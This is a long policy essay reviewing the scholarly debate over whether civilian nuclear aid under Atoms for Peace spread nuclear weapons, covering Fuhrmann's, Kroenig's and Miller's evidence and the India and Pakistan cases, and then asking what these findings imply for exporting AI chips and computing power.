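# Atoms for Peace and nuclear proliferation: what the record of civilian nuclear aid implies for sharing AI

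## Atoms for Peace and Fuhrmann's finding that civilian aid spread nuclear weapons

Atoms for Peace was a United States policy, begun in 1953, of giving other countries civilian nuclear technology in return for a promise not to build weapons with it. The Soviet Union, Canada, France and other suppliers soon adopted similar policies. Between 1950 and 2000, governments signed more than 2,000 such agreements, covering research reactors, power stations, fuel and the training of scientists. In *Spreading Temptation*, the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann (2009) found that countries receiving this aid became more likely to start a nuclear weapons programme and to acquire a bomb. If he is right, a policy meant to limit the spread of nuclear weapons helped to spread them. Other scholars think he has the cause wrong. The dispute also matters for artificial intelligence, which has both civilian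 and military uses, because governments and companies are now deciding how much of it to share and on what terms.

### The speech, the agency and the treaty

President Dwight Eisenhower presented Atoms for Peace to the United Nations General Assembly on 8 December 1953. The Soviet Union had its own bomb by then, and Eisenhower (1953), in *Atoms for Peace Speech*, told the delegates that the knowledge several nations held would "eventually be shared by others, possibly all others". He proposed that governments with nuclear stockpiles give some of their uranium and other fissionable material to a new international agency. The agency would keep the material out of warheads and allocate it for farming, medicine and, as a special purpose, electricity in the "power-starved areas of the world". Eisenhower also thought it an advantage that the plan could begin before a complete system of worldwide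 inspection was in place, since setting one up would have meant years of quarrelling with Moscow.

The United Nations approved the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in October 1956, according to Milestone Documents' *Dwight D. Eisenhower*, and the agency opened the following year. Its statute gives it two competing aims, to "accelerate and enlarge" the contribution of atomic energy to peace, health and prosperity, and to ensure, "so far as it is able", that its help does not serve any military purpose. The fuel bank never became significant. Most help went directly between governments under bilateral agreements, which the US Congress had made possible by rewriting the Atomic Energy Act in 1954, while the IAEA ran smaller technical cooperation projects.

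The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970, turned this practice into a general bargain. States without nuclear weapons promised never to acquire them and to accept safeguards, the inspections and accounting meant to detect the diversion of civilian nuclear material to weapons. In return, Article IV recognises their "inalienable right" to nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, and the parties promise to help one another exercise it. The five states that had already tested a bomb kept their weapons and promised to negotiate towards disarmament.

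The trouble with the bargain is that most of a civilian nuclear programme is dual-use, meaning it has both civilian and military uses. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to 3 to 5 per cent in the isotope uranium-235, while a bomb needs about 90 per cent, and the same kind of plant can produce either. Reactors also make plutonium whenever they run, and a reprocessing plant can separate it chemically from the spent fuel for use in a bomb. Reactors that use graphite or heavy water are best suited to making plutonium for bombs, but according to *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller, 2017), the light-water reactors in most of the world's power stations can make it too. A physicist who has learned to run a reactor abroad also has some of the skills that a weapons laboratory would need.

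This was already known in 1953. The Acheson-Lilienthal report, a 1946 US government study of how to bring atomic energy under international control, had concluded that a country needs the same industry for bombs as for civilian power. Suppliers responded by distinguishing between kinds of nuclear aid. Specialists use "peaceful nuclear cooperation" for one state supplying another with nuclear equipment, materials or expertise for civilian use. They use "sensitive nuclear assistance" for help with enriching uranium, reprocessing plutonium or designing a bomb, and for the transfer of weapon-usable material. Over time exporters grew wary of selling enrichment and reprocessing plants but continued to treat reactors and training as fairly safe, an assumption Fuhrmann disputes.

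### How aid could lead to a bomb

Fuhrmann's theory applies even to governments that accept civilian aid in good faith. A government can ask for a research reactor because its hospitals need isotopes, sign the peaceful-use pledge sincerely and keep to it for years. Meanwhile, engineers return from training in foreign laboratories, the reactor goes into service, and a ministry learns how to run a large technical project. A weapons programme would now take less money and time, whether or not anyone in the government has considered one, because the country has already done part of the work. It would also be more likely to succeed, because the country now has people who have handled nuclear material and operated complicated equipment.

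Civilian nuclear aid may change nothing while the country receiving it feels secure. But if a neighbour tests a bomb or a war goes badly, ministers reconsider their options. If the country has no nuclear background, building a weapon is slow, expensive and quite likely to fail, so they drop the idea and look for an ally. After fifteen years of foreign help, someone can tell them that it would take a few years and estimate the cost.

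The idea is older than Fuhrmann's article. Miller quotes the physicist John Holdren, who wrote in 1983 that having a nuclear energy programme might tempt a state to build weapons in response to a provocation too weak to justify starting from scratch. Fuhrmann extended the idea from power stations to all kinds of civilian nuclear aid, tied it to the timing of threats, and tested it.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a bomb is worth 10 to a state in peacetime and 30 in a crisis, and that a weapons programme costs 40 without past aid and 25 with it.

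| | Cost of programme | Net gain in peace | Net gain in a crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| State without past aid | 40 | −30 | −10 |
| State with past aid | 25 | −15 | +5 |

Only the aided state in a crisis comes out ahead, so only it starts a programme. The expected worth of an attempt is the bomb's worth multiplied by the state's estimate of its chance of success. If the same state put that chance at 70 per cent, the expected worth would be 21, less than the cost of 25, and it would not start. It has to rate its chances above 83 per cent for the attempt to be worthwhile. Foreign training can therefore change the decision by raising a state's confidence, even where it saves no money.

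In this example, aid should make no difference to a state that values a bomb at 60, because it will go ahead without help. Nor should it matter to a state that never values a bomb above 20, which will not go ahead even with help. Aid changes the decision only for governments that value a bomb between 25 and 40. Only the historical record can settle whether many real governments have ever been in that range.

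### What Fuhrmann measured

Fuhrmann assembled a new dataset of more than 2,000 bilateral civilian nuclear cooperation agreements from 1950 to 2000. His unit of analysis is the country-year, so Pakistan in 1971 and Pakistan in 1972 are separate observations. For each country in each year, the data show how much cooperation it had built up, how threatened it was, and whether it began a weapons programme or obtained a weapon.

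Fuhrmann tested pursuit, which means taking serious steps towards a nuclear weapon, separately from acquisition, which means obtaining one. This matters because Miller's review of the literature describes several routes from civilian energy to bombs, and they predict different patterns. If a civilian programme makes weapons work cheaper and easier, both pursuit and acquisition should rise. If it mostly creates a nuclear bureaucracy that lobbies for a bigger project, the effect should appear in pursuit. If it mostly gives a determined government an innocent excuse for buying suspicious equipment, the effect should appear only in acquisition. Fuhrmann's theory is about cost and competence, so it predicts that both pursuit and acquisition should rise, and he found that both did.

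Rich industrial states sign more nuclear agreements and would also find a bomb easier to build, so a raw comparison would have meant little. Fuhrmann's statistical tests therefore control for factors that earlier researchers had linked to proliferation, such as wealth and industrial capacity, standing rivalries, an alliance with a nuclear-armed power, and the type of government. They also include militarized disputes, meaning threats, displays or uses of military force between states, as a measure of insecurity, both separately and as an interaction with aid. The interaction tests his theory that a given amount of aid adds more risk in a country that is often in conflict than in one that is not. The results supported this. Fuhrmann reports that recipients of peaceful nuclear aid were more likely to begin weapons programmes and more likely to complete them, "especially when they are also faced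 with security threats."

Fuhrmann used the words "much more likely" in *Iran's Nuclear Program*, a guest post for the Council on Foreign Relations, but even a large relative increase can leave the yearly risk small. Seven states obtained their first nuclear weapon between 1950 and 2000: Britain, France, China, Israel, India, South Africa and Pakistan. The world had about 75 independent states at the start of that period and about 190 at the end, which comes to very roughly 6,500 country-years, so the average chance that a given state would acquire the bomb in a given year was about 0.1 per cent. Suppose, for illustration, that heavy aid multiplied this by five. The yearly chance would rise by 400 per cent, to 0.5 per cent, leaving a 99.5 per cent chance that the state would not acquire the bomb that year. Over twenty years, its chance of acquiring the bomb would be nearly 10 per cent, against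 2 per cent for the average state.

The acquisition result calls for caution because it is based on only seven events. That is a small sample for estimating the effect of any one cause, let alone how two combine, and coding one or two events differently could change the result. The result on pursuit is somewhat more reliable because more weapons programmes began than succeeded, but most counts still put the number of states that seriously pursued a bomb at under twenty.

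Fuhrmann's boldest claim is that the danger extends beyond enrichment and reprocessing plants. He argues that even help that suppliers regard as innocuous, such as training nuclear scientists or providing research and power reactors, makes countries more likely to pursue and acquire nuclear weapons. According to the summary of his article, "'Proliferation-proof' nuclear assistance does not exist." The reason is that civilian aid transfers knowledge as well as material. Inspectors can count fuel rods, but they cannot take back what a visiting engineer has learned, and skills gained on a small research reactor carry over to a larger one that nobody inspects. Because the claim is about likelihood, it is consistent with the fact that most recipients of training and reactors never pursued nuclear weapons.

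This claim was also the most likely to draw objections, because it leaves suppliers with no safe product to sell. *Civilian Nuclear Cooperation and the Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues, 2010) challenged Fuhrmann's article in the same journal a year later. Miller has since argued that civilian energy programmes bring political restraints that offset the technical help.

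Fuhrmann makes his case most fully in his book *Atomic Assistance* (2012), which extends the data back to 1945 and is more exact about how much aid matters and when. According to a summary from the Rising Powers Initiative, countries that receive higher levels of assistance are, on average, more likely to pursue and acquire the bomb, especially if they go through an international crisis after the aid arrives. If a threatened government seeks reactors because it already wants a bomb, the threat comes before the aid. A crisis that follows the aid fits Fuhrmann's theory much better, although the government may have secretly wanted weapons all along.

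The book also examines decisions in particular countries, including some that chose not to build weapons. Japan received extensive American help and went on to reprocess plutonium at home, but it has never built a weapon. In the terms of the invented example, a bomb would cost Japan as little as it would cost any country, but American protection reduces what a bomb would be worth to it. Fuhrmann also points to North Korea and South Africa, which did build weapons and whose scientists had trained under civilian cooperation in the Soviet Union and the United States respectively. Those two cases bear most directly on the claim about training, since the two countries received mainly knowledge.

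Fuhrmann has little confidence in safeguards. He cites Iran, Iraq, Libya and South Korea as states that evaded the rules with relative ease. He proposes that suppliers require customers to renounce their own enrichment and reprocessing plants as a condition of any help. This is broadly consistent with his view that no aid is safe, because a supplier that cannot prevent its customers from learning can at least try to keep the remaining steps expensive.

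### India and Pakistan

The original article backs its statistics with two short case studies, and India's is the more damning. In 1955 Canada agreed to build India a 40-megawatt research reactor, which became known as CIRUS because the United States also contributed, supplying the heavy water. India promised to use the reactor and its fissile material only for peaceful purposes. The IAEA did not yet exist, and no inspectors ever checked whether India kept its promise. In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device in the Rajasthan desert, using plutonium from CIRUS, and called it a peaceful nuclear explosion. A 2006 commentary from the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute in Washington, calls Canada "the true mother of the Indian nuclear bomb".

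The order of events fits Fuhrmann's theory closely. CIRUS started up in 1960. India lost a border war with China in 1962, and China tested its first bomb in October 1964. Within days Homi Bhabha, the physicist who ran India's atomic energy programme, said on the radio that fifty atomic bombs would cost less than 100 million rupees, about $21 million at the time. The government approved work on a nuclear explosive soon afterwards. Bhabha's estimate was far too low and the test took another decade, but the theory only requires leaders to believe that a bomb is within reach. India needed the reactor for its 1974 bomb, but it also had to separate the plutonium from the spent fuel, which it did in a reprocessing plant it built at Trombay.

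Pakistan supports the finding about pursuing nuclear weapons better than the finding about acquiring them. It too had a civilian programme with foreign help, including a Canadian power reactor near Karachi and scientists trained in the West. In December 1971 it lost a war with India and, with it, East Pakistan, now Bangladesh. In January 1972 its president, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, called the country's scientists together and told them he wanted a bomb. This is the sequence the theory predicts for pursuit, with aid followed by a severe shock and then a weapons programme. But Pakistan's first weapons used uranium enriched in centrifuges whose designs the engineer A. Q. Khan had taken from his employer's project in the Netherlands, outside any cooperation agreement. Civilian training plausibly helped Pakistan use the stolen designs, but that is a weaker link than a reactor that produced the plutonium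 for a weapon.

Martin recounts in *Canadian Nuclear Cooperation with India & Pakistan* that Canada suspended nuclear cooperation with India after the test and formally ended it in May 1976, when talks on stricter safeguards had failed. Similar talks with Pakistan also failed, and by then both countries had the reactors and the trained staff.

### Why suppliers gave the aid anyway

The overlap between civilian and military nuclear technology had been public knowledge since 1946, so ignorance does not explain the suppliers' behaviour. A companion study, *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side* (Fuhrmann 2009), used the same agreements to examine which pairs of countries signed them. Suppliers favoured their allies, states that shared an enemy with them and, if they were democracies, other democracies. They used nuclear aid, like other foreign aid, to win friends. Fuhrmann found very little evidence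 that they followed non-proliferation norms in choosing their customers.

*Atomic Assistance* also identifies oil as a motive for nuclear aid. The United States helped Iran's nuclear programme from 1957 to 1979, when the Shah was an ally, to maintain the alliance and gain some influence over Iranian oil pricing. The aid included the Tehran Research Reactor, enriched uranium to fuel it, and "hot cells", shielded rooms in which technicians can separate plutonium. The equipment stayed in Iran after the 1979 revolution, and between 1988 and 1992 Iran ran secret reprocessing experiments on fuel pellets it had irradiated in the American-supplied reactor. France, Italy and Brazil, which all bought Iraqi oil, exported nuclear technology to Iraq between 1975 and 1981. Fuhrmann judges that Iraq probably meant to put the French reactor, Osiraq, to military use, but Israel bombed it in 1981.

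Between 2001 and 2008, the United States gradually restored nuclear cooperation with India despite the Indian test. The Carnegie commentary describes some of the deal's supporters as eager for a grand alliance against China. One of the deal's architects apparently thought India had too few nuclear weapons.

A supplier that chooses customers because they share its enemies is choosing the states most likely to face a later crisis that makes a bomb attractive. Suppliers with these motives therefore sent nuclear technology where, on Fuhrmann's account, it would do the most harm. Their choices also make that harm harder to measure, because a state with dangerous neighbours has reasons to want a bomb whether or not anyone sends it a reactor.

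## The case that civilian nuclear aid was not the main cause

Christoph Bluth, Matthew Kroenig, Rensselaer Lee and William Sailor criticized Fuhrmann's article in the summer 2010 issue of *International Security*, which also printed his reply. The most important possible weaknesses in Fuhrmann's result are reverse causation and the breadth of his measure. States already interested in weapons may seek out aid, so that the interest causes the aid. His measure also counts agreements to train scientists along with agreements to build reactors.

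### Whether the wish for a bomb came first

Reverse causation alone can produce a large correlation between nuclear aid and weapons programmes. Suppose that 10 of 100 states secretly want a bomb, and that 8 of those 10 sign up for foreign nuclear aid, compared with 30 of the other 90. Suppose also that half the states that want a bomb start a weapons programme, with or without aid. Then 4 of the 38 aided states (about 11 per cent) start one, compared with 1 of the 62 unaided states (under 2 per cent), even though aid had no effect.

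Some governments wanted nuclear weapons before they had power reactors. Miller recounts that Sweden set up its nuclear energy programme in the late 1940s partly to lay the foundation for a weapons programme. Taiwan and South Korea started building power reactors in the 1970s, shortly after launching weapons programmes. France, North Korea and South Africa also began weapons work before they had a power reactor under construction. None of these cases is evidence that having reactors leads governments with no interest in weapons to want them.

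Fuhrmann's best answer is that the risk of proliferation was greatest where a crisis followed the aid, as in India. A crisis that came after the aid cannot have caused it, but a long-standing private ambition to build weapons could still have caused both the aid and the weapons programme.

Fuhrmann documented that suppliers preferred to aid their allies and the enemies of their enemies, which could bias the result either way. An ally under American or Soviet protection has less need of its own bomb, so aid to allies should make aid in general look safer than it is. Aid to states with dangerous enemies should make it look riskier than it is, and nobody has shown which bias is larger.

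### Kroenig's case against sensitive assistance

In *Importing the Bomb*, Kroenig (2009) studied sensitive nuclear assistance separately and identified twelve states that had received it by 2000. Three of them had the bomb by then: China with Soviet help, Israel with French help, and Pakistan with help from France and China. In 1958 Israel had an atomic energy commission and a small research reactor. France then built it a large reactor and a reprocessing plant at Dimona, trained its scientists and gave it a weapon design, and by 1967 Israel had assembled its first weapon. After controlling for wealth, industry, rivalries, alliances, type of government and trade, Kroenig estimated that sensitive assistance raised a state's risk of acquiring the bomb by 711 per cent, to about eight times the risk without it.

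Kroenig also tested whether foreign help with building a research or power reactor had the same effect, and found that it did not. States that received such help were less likely to acquire weapons in every version of the test, and the difference was statistically significant in some of them. He suggests that the NPT bargain may be working, with states giving up the option of a bomb in return for reactors. If so, suppliers were right to ration enrichment and reprocessing plants and to sell reactors fairly freely.

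But the evidence for this is thin. Kroenig reports that his main result loses statistical significance if he drops any two of China, Israel and Pakistan, because that leaves only one recipient that later built a bomb. In his reactor test, he also treats a country that once received a small research reactor the same as one that had decades of foreign help, whereas Fuhrmann measured how much cooperation a country had accumulated.

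India is an awkward case for Kroenig. He leaves it off his list of twelve recipients of sensitive assistance because he does not count help with a research reactor, yet one such reactor, CIRUS, made the plutonium for India's 1974 explosion. South Africa is not on the list either, so two of the five states that obtained their first weapon between 1961 and 2000 did so without sensitive assistance as he defines it.

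Fuhrmann responded to the criticism that his measure was too broad by separating the agreements by type. In *Atomic Assistance* he found that states with agreements on nuclear power were also more likely to pursue weapons. Miller points out that more than twenty countries in Fuhrmann's data signed such agreements but never began building a power reactor. For those countries, the number of agreements may be a better measure of the government's interest in nuclear technology than of the aid it received, which again raises the problem of reverse causation. Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow found that bilateral aid was not statistically significant for 1972 to 2000 once they also counted IAEA projects.

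### Countries with power reactors

In his 2017 study, Miller counted reactors instead of agreements. He classed a country as having a nuclear energy programme if it had a power reactor operating or under construction. Twenty-eight countries met that test between 1945 and 2009 and never pursued nuclear weapons, including Japan, Finland and both Germanys, all of which had reason to feel threatened. This count slightly overstates his case, because seven of the 28 are successor states, such as Ukraine and Slovakia, that inherited their reactors at independence, and another four never finished theirs. The other 17 built and ran power reactors.

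The order of events also supports Miller's argument. Only Argentina, Brazil, India, Iran and Pakistan began building a power reactor before starting a weapons programme, and Iran had suspended work on its reactor by the time its weapons programme started. Only Argentina had a power reactor running when its weapons programme began, and scholars dispute whether it ever wanted a bomb. Pakistan's first power reactor started running eleven months after its weapons programme began.

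Miller then compared the chance that a country would start pursuing weapons in a given year, from 1954 to 2000.

| Country's situation | Yearly chance of starting pursuit | Country-years |
|---|---|---|
| Power reactor operating | 0.17% | 592 |
| No power reactor operating | 0.25% | 5,606 |
| Power reactor operating or under construction | 0.51% | 780 |
| Neither operating nor under construction | 0.20% | 5,418 |

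Countries with a working reactor were slightly less likely to start a nuclear weapons programme than countries without one. But if reactors under construction are also counted, countries with an energy programme were two and a half times as likely to start a weapons programme in a given year as countries without one. If energy programmes made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in ten (p = 0.10).

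Most of the gap disappears once Miller accounts for wealth and industry. In that model, a country with an energy programme has 40 per cent higher odds of starting to pursue weapons in a given year, an odds ratio of 1.4. The odds ratio for industrial capacity, which he measured by steel and electricity, is 7.24. Countries that can make steel and generate a lot of power tend to build reactors and are also the best able to build bombs. Miller estimated a negative effect of energy programmes in seven of his nine models, and he could not distinguish the effect from zero in any of them.

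This is good evidence against a strong, automatic link between power stations and bombs, but it cannot exclude a moderate one. The percentages in the table imply only four starts among countries with energy programmes and eleven among the rest. On those counts, a rough 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio between the two rates runs from 0.8 to about 8, which is consistent with anything from a small protective effect to a very large harmful one. Miller acknowledges that his tests have limited statistical power. He also shows that the results are sensitive to single countries. In the model without economic controls, removing Iran raises the p-value from 0.09 to 0.26.

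Acquisition is even harder to study. Of the states that pursued weapons from 1954 onwards, 4 of the 9 with energy programmes (44 per cent) acquired them, compared with 3 of the 8 without (37.5 per cent). The first group was France, India, Pakistan and South Africa, and the second was China, Israel and North Korea. North Korea could belong in either group, since an international consortium briefly worked on a power reactor there in 2002 and 2003. Counting it as a state with an energy programme changes the rates to 50 per cent and about 29 per cent, roughly tripling the gap. When Miller used two other scholars' lists of weapons programmes, he found no consistent advantage for states with energy programmes.

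### Scrutiny and the threat of a cut-off

Miller describes two political restraints that offset the technical help, and thinks both exist largely because governments have worried since the 1940s about the link between nuclear energy and nuclear weapons.

A nuclear energy programme exposes a country to scrutiny. A country that builds power stations buys equipment from foreign firms, employs scientists whom intelligence agencies can identify, and usually has to admit inspectors. Miller tested this on 60 declassified American intelligence assessments of 15 countries that were pursuing weapons. Analysts underestimated the weapons programme in 15 per cent of the assessments of countries with power reactors built or under construction, and in 52 per cent of the others. They overestimated it in 48 per cent of the assessments of countries with reactors and 15 per cent of the others, so they were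 not more accurate overall about the countries with reactors. But an overestimate can still prompt a government to act. The United States had sanctions in force in 29 per cent of the years in which a country with an energy programme was pursuing weapons, against 9 per cent for countries without one.

Analysts who look only for the civilian route to a weapon can miss other routes, as happened with Iraq. In 1983 the CIA found no identifiable weapons programme there and judged that Iraq's chances of building a weapon depended heavily on a foreign supplier selling it a large reactor. Iraq went on to acquire enrichment technology largely in secret, and by the 1991 Gulf War it was probably only a few years from a crude weapon. The 60 assessments may also be unrepresentative, because the US government chooses what to declassify and may have held back its worst misses.

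The second restraint is dependence on foreign suppliers. When Miller wrote, 31 countries had working nuclear power stations, but only twelve made fuel rods for light-water reactors, and a few firms built most of the reactors. A customer caught working on a bomb could therefore lose its electricity. In 1977 most Taiwanese officials at a meeting on American demands argued for accepting them, because nuclear plants would soon supply half the island's electricity and Washington controlled the fuel. Canada threatened to withhold power reactors from South Korea unless Seoul gave up a planned reprocessing plant. Taiwan and South Korea both abandoned their weapons programmes in the late 1970s.

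Sweden began its nuclear programme partly as a route to the bomb, but the programme made the bomb more expensive because it left Sweden dependent, almost by accident, on the United States. Sweden's reactors used American heavy water, and using them for weapons would have breached the spirit of its agreement with Washington. Light-water reactors then turned out to be cheaper, but they needed American enriched uranium and came with American inspections.

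All these governments were friendly with the United States, and Taiwan and South Korea also feared losing American protection and money. Miller uses the cases to check whether his explanation is plausible, and they can't support much more than that.

In the invented example of a state in a crisis, a bomb was worth 30 to the state and a weapons programme cost 25 after past aid, so it went ahead. If starting a programme also meant losing nuclear trade worth 10, the total cost would rise to 35 and the state would hold back. Past aid would still make its bomb cheaper than the 40 that an unaided state would pay, but the saving would no longer change the decision.

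A cut-off has to be likely as well as painful to deter ministers. If they put the chance of one at 40 per cent, the expected loss from it is only 4, the total is 29 and they go ahead. They stop only if they think the chance is above 50 per cent. Scrutiny makes a cut-off more likely and dependence makes it more damaging, but neither helps much if the supplier is unwilling to act. France, India, Pakistan and South Africa all got nuclear weapons. The United States never threatened France with sanctions. It imposed them on India and Pakistan in the late 1970s, then waived them when other interests took priority. South Africa's leaders expected sanctions to continue because of apartheid, whatever they did about the bomb.

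### How far this answers Fuhrmann

Miller tested whether energy programmes lead to bombs, while Fuhrmann studied the effect of aid. Miller left out research reactors and training, which make up much of the aid Fuhrmann studied. He also deliberately left cooperation agreements out of his models, because energy programmes may lead to bombs partly by bringing in foreign technology, and holding that technology constant would hide some of the effect he was looking for. This makes his test fairer to the view he disputes, but it means he did not estimate the effect of aid.

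Miller accepts that cooperation agreements may raise the odds of proliferation while energy programmes do not. He argues that a power programme is large, visible and valuable, so a threat to it hurts a government, whereas losing a cooperation agreement may do it very little harm. If he is right, Fuhrmann's warning applies best to the smaller kinds of aid. A country that has sent fifty physicists abroad for training, for example, has gained skills, and its supplier has almost nothing to withhold once they have come home.

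Nuclear power programmes have also left behind considerable capacity to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel. Twenty-one countries have built enrichment or reprocessing facilities without acquiring a weapon, and fifteen of them had nuclear energy programmes. Miller credits political restraint for much of their decision not to acquire weapons. He may be right, but restraint can lapse while the facilities remain. American leverage had already shrunk by 2017, when US vendors had sold only 4 of the 60 reactors under construction worldwide. Miller replies that the United States can still use trade, finance and security commitments, as it did to bring Iran into negotiations before the 2015 nuclear deal.

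Miller therefore opposes the kind of condition Fuhrmann proposes, that customers first renounce enrichment and reprocessing. He argues that these customers can go to Russia or another supplier that asks for less, and that the United States then loses its influence over them.

### Aid that fails and bombs without aid

Aid may also be less useful to a weapons programme than Fuhrmann assumes. As Kroenig recounts, the political scientist Alexander Montgomery argued in 2005 that recipients still struggle without tacit knowledge, the practical skill that comes from long experience rather than blueprints. Montgomery's later chapter *Stop Helping Me* argues that assistance can even impede a nuclear programme. Gas centrifuges enrich uranium by spinning it at about 300 metres per second, and inexperienced engineers often cannot stop them from spinning out of control and crashing. Libya received enrichment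 technology and a weapon design from Pakistan and still had no bomb when it gave up its programme.

Montgomery's objection is strongest when equipment is supplied without technicians. But when China supplied Pakistan with enrichment technology in the early 1980s, its technicians stayed until the plant was working. Fuhrmann's claim about training is largely about people, so the objection does not refute it.

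A country may also be able to build a bomb without foreign help. Kemp (2014) argues in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* that the basic 1960s centrifuge may now be within the reach of developing countries. According to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), a news report on the article, Kemp found that 14 countries had acquired centrifuges with minimal technical and human resources, and that access to technology had stopped being a real constraint in the 1970s and 1980s. A centrifuge plant needs no reactor and is easy to hide. In the invented example, if the cost of starting from scratch fell from 40 to 28, a state that valued a bomb at 30 would go ahead with or without past aid.

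Iraq is a reason not to take Kemp's argument too far. Kroenig notes that Iraq spent billions of dollars in the 1980s on several enrichment methods, including centrifuges, and failed. The argument also applies better to recent decades than to the 1950s, when India would have found a reactor like CIRUS hard to build alone. If Kemp is right about the present, though, the main reason so few states have the bomb is that few want one badly enough. He therefore tells policymakers to work on reducing demand for nuclear weapons.

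### Work since 2017 and the common ground

Later research has given suppliers a further defence. In *Supply to Deny*, Gibbons (2019) used case studies of government decisions to argue that offers of nuclear technology persuaded states to join non-proliferation agreements, above all the NPT. Membership made it harder to pursue a bomb later. A statistical model that held treaty membership constant would miss this benefit. But some of those states may never have wanted a bomb, in which case the offer secured a promise they would have kept anyway, so reverse causation is a problem for aid's defenders too. *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, examines whether statistics can isolate the treaty's effect at all.

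Fuhrmann has accepted much of Miller's account of sanctions. In a roundtable (Saunders, Coe and colleagues 2019) on Miller's 2018 book *Stopping the Bomb*, he praised its explanation of how sanctions work and noted its implication that far more than nine states would have the bomb without them. Two other reviewers thought Miller had neglected the role of supply. One of them, Julia Macdonald, pointed out that exporters formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to tighten their sales rules in the same years that American sanctions took hold, so it is hard to tell which of the two limited proliferation.

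Both sides can accept that the effect of aid depends on what the supplier transfers, to whom, and whether it keeps any leverage afterwards. Both would consider a reprocessing plant dangerous in a threatened industrial state that can make its own fuel, and a light-water reactor much less dangerous in a protected ally that imports all its fuel. They still disagree about training and small research reactors, which Kroenig considers fairly safe and Fuhrmann does not. These forms of aid leave the supplier with little it can withhold later.

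## Sharing computing power: exported chips and remote access

Compute, the chips and data centres that train and run AI models, looks more like a reactor than a training course for physicists, because it is physical and expensive and only a few firms can supply it. How much a supplier country can withhold later depends on whether it sells the chips outright, has one of its own companies run a data centre in the recipient's country, or rents out machines that stay in its own territory.

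### Whether nuclear history is any guide

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) models its proposal on Eisenhower's speech. The United States and its allies would regulate their most capable AI systems to prevent catastrophes, share the benefits with states that would otherwise miss out, and keep chips and cloud computing from states that stayed outside. Members could receive cheap access to models, reserved computing capacity, training or cash. These benefits would compensate them for accepting regulation, and the threat of losing chips would discourage them from breaking the rules. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a similar bargain, in which exporters would sell advanced chips in large quantities only to countries that met an international agency's safeguards.

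O'Keefe acknowledges that under his own plan a recipient could "defect from the agreement but still walk away with shared assets", such as compute and model weights. He concludes that sharing has to empower recipients and also survive their defection, but he leaves open how to achieve both.

*Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, rejects the nuclear model altogether. It argues that AI is a general-purpose technology with uses across the whole economy, and that suppliers cannot control any of its inputs as tightly as plutonium or enriched uranium. It also argues that AI's strategic value is a matter of degree, whereas even one old, crude bomb transforms a state's position.

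Chips do have general uses, which makes their misuse harder to spot. An inspector can measure whether uranium is enriched to 4 or 90 per cent, but the same rack of chips can run hospital software one day and sort intercepted phone calls the next. Because chips have so many uses, a country also loses far more by going without them than by going without a research reactor.

The other two objections partly offset each other. The IAEA estimates that one bomb takes about 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, so nuclear controls have to prevent nearly all diversion. If the value of AI rises gradually with the amount of compute, a control that lets 5 per cent of the chips through still holds back most of the capability. AI Frontiers cites large-scale smuggling to China as evidence that chips are hard to control. The smuggling does show that some chips get through, but the effectiveness of the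 controls also depends on how large a share that is.

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and found that much of their value does not depend on AI closely resembling nuclear technology. Researchers can use the analogy to find concepts for describing competition between states, learn from policies that failed, and make ambitious proposals easier to discuss. Finding that a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI is also useful.

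This is a fair defence of using history as a warning, but a warning still needs some reason to think that the same cause applies. Fuhrmann's mechanism, in which civilian help makes a later weapons programme cheaper, requires only that the technology is dual-use and that the benefit lasts. Both conditions can be checked for chips without assuming that AI resembles a bomb in any other way.

None of these works uses Fuhrmann's evidence. Hatz does not cite him, and neither does *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), the most detailed comparison of chips with nuclear material. Applying his findings to chips therefore combines two separate literatures and is an inference that still needs testing.

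### What would count as proliferation

Fuhrmann could count states that had acquired a bomb. AI has no equivalent of a first nuclear test, so a definition of AI proliferation has to specify which ability counts. One workable definition is that AI proliferates when a state becomes able to use it for a particular dangerous purpose, on a significant scale, and can continue after the supplier objects. The purpose might be attacking another country's power grid, designing a pathogen or monitoring a whole population. Pursuit would be a government programme to gain that ability, and acquisition would be having it without needing the supplier's consent. A ministry that abuses a rented service until the supplier closes its account would not have acquired the ability under this definition, even though it has done harm.

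The scale is the difficult part. In November 2025 the United States approved the sale of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's advanced chips to each of two Gulf companies. Suppose each chip sustains 10<sup>15</sup> calculations a second during training, a rough figure for that generation. Using Belfield's estimates of the size of training runs, 35,000 of them would need:

| Training run | Calculations | Time needed |
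|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023 | 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> | About a week |
| The usual threshold for extra regulatory scrutiny in 2024 | 10<sup>26</sup> | About 33 days |
| The largest run that might be possible by 2030 | 2 × 10<sup>29</sup> | About 180 years |

The danger of such a shipment depends on what the recipient wants to do with it. It would be useless for catching up with the leading laboratories in 2030. But a model that can help design a pathogen stays dangerous however far it falls behind the leading models. The risk from cyberattacks is somewhere in between, because defenders can use newer models to find and fix weaknesses.

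### The comparison with uranium

Sastry and colleagues compare training a model with enriching uranium. A data centre corresponds to an enrichment plant, a chip to a centrifuge, and the model to the enriched uranium. They argue that governments can regulate compute because large data centres are easy to detect, sellers can refuse to supply chips, buyers' chips can be counted, and very few companies make the most advanced ones. Some steps in making AI chips have only one manufacturer, while each of the dual-use goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59.

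The comparison with centrifuges suggests that chips are a riskier export than a power reactor that runs on imported fuel. Selling centrifuges is sensitive nuclear assistance, the kind Kroenig found most dangerous. Treating chip sales as equivalent would be too harsh, because nearly all countries have a civilian need for chips and few have one for centrifuges.

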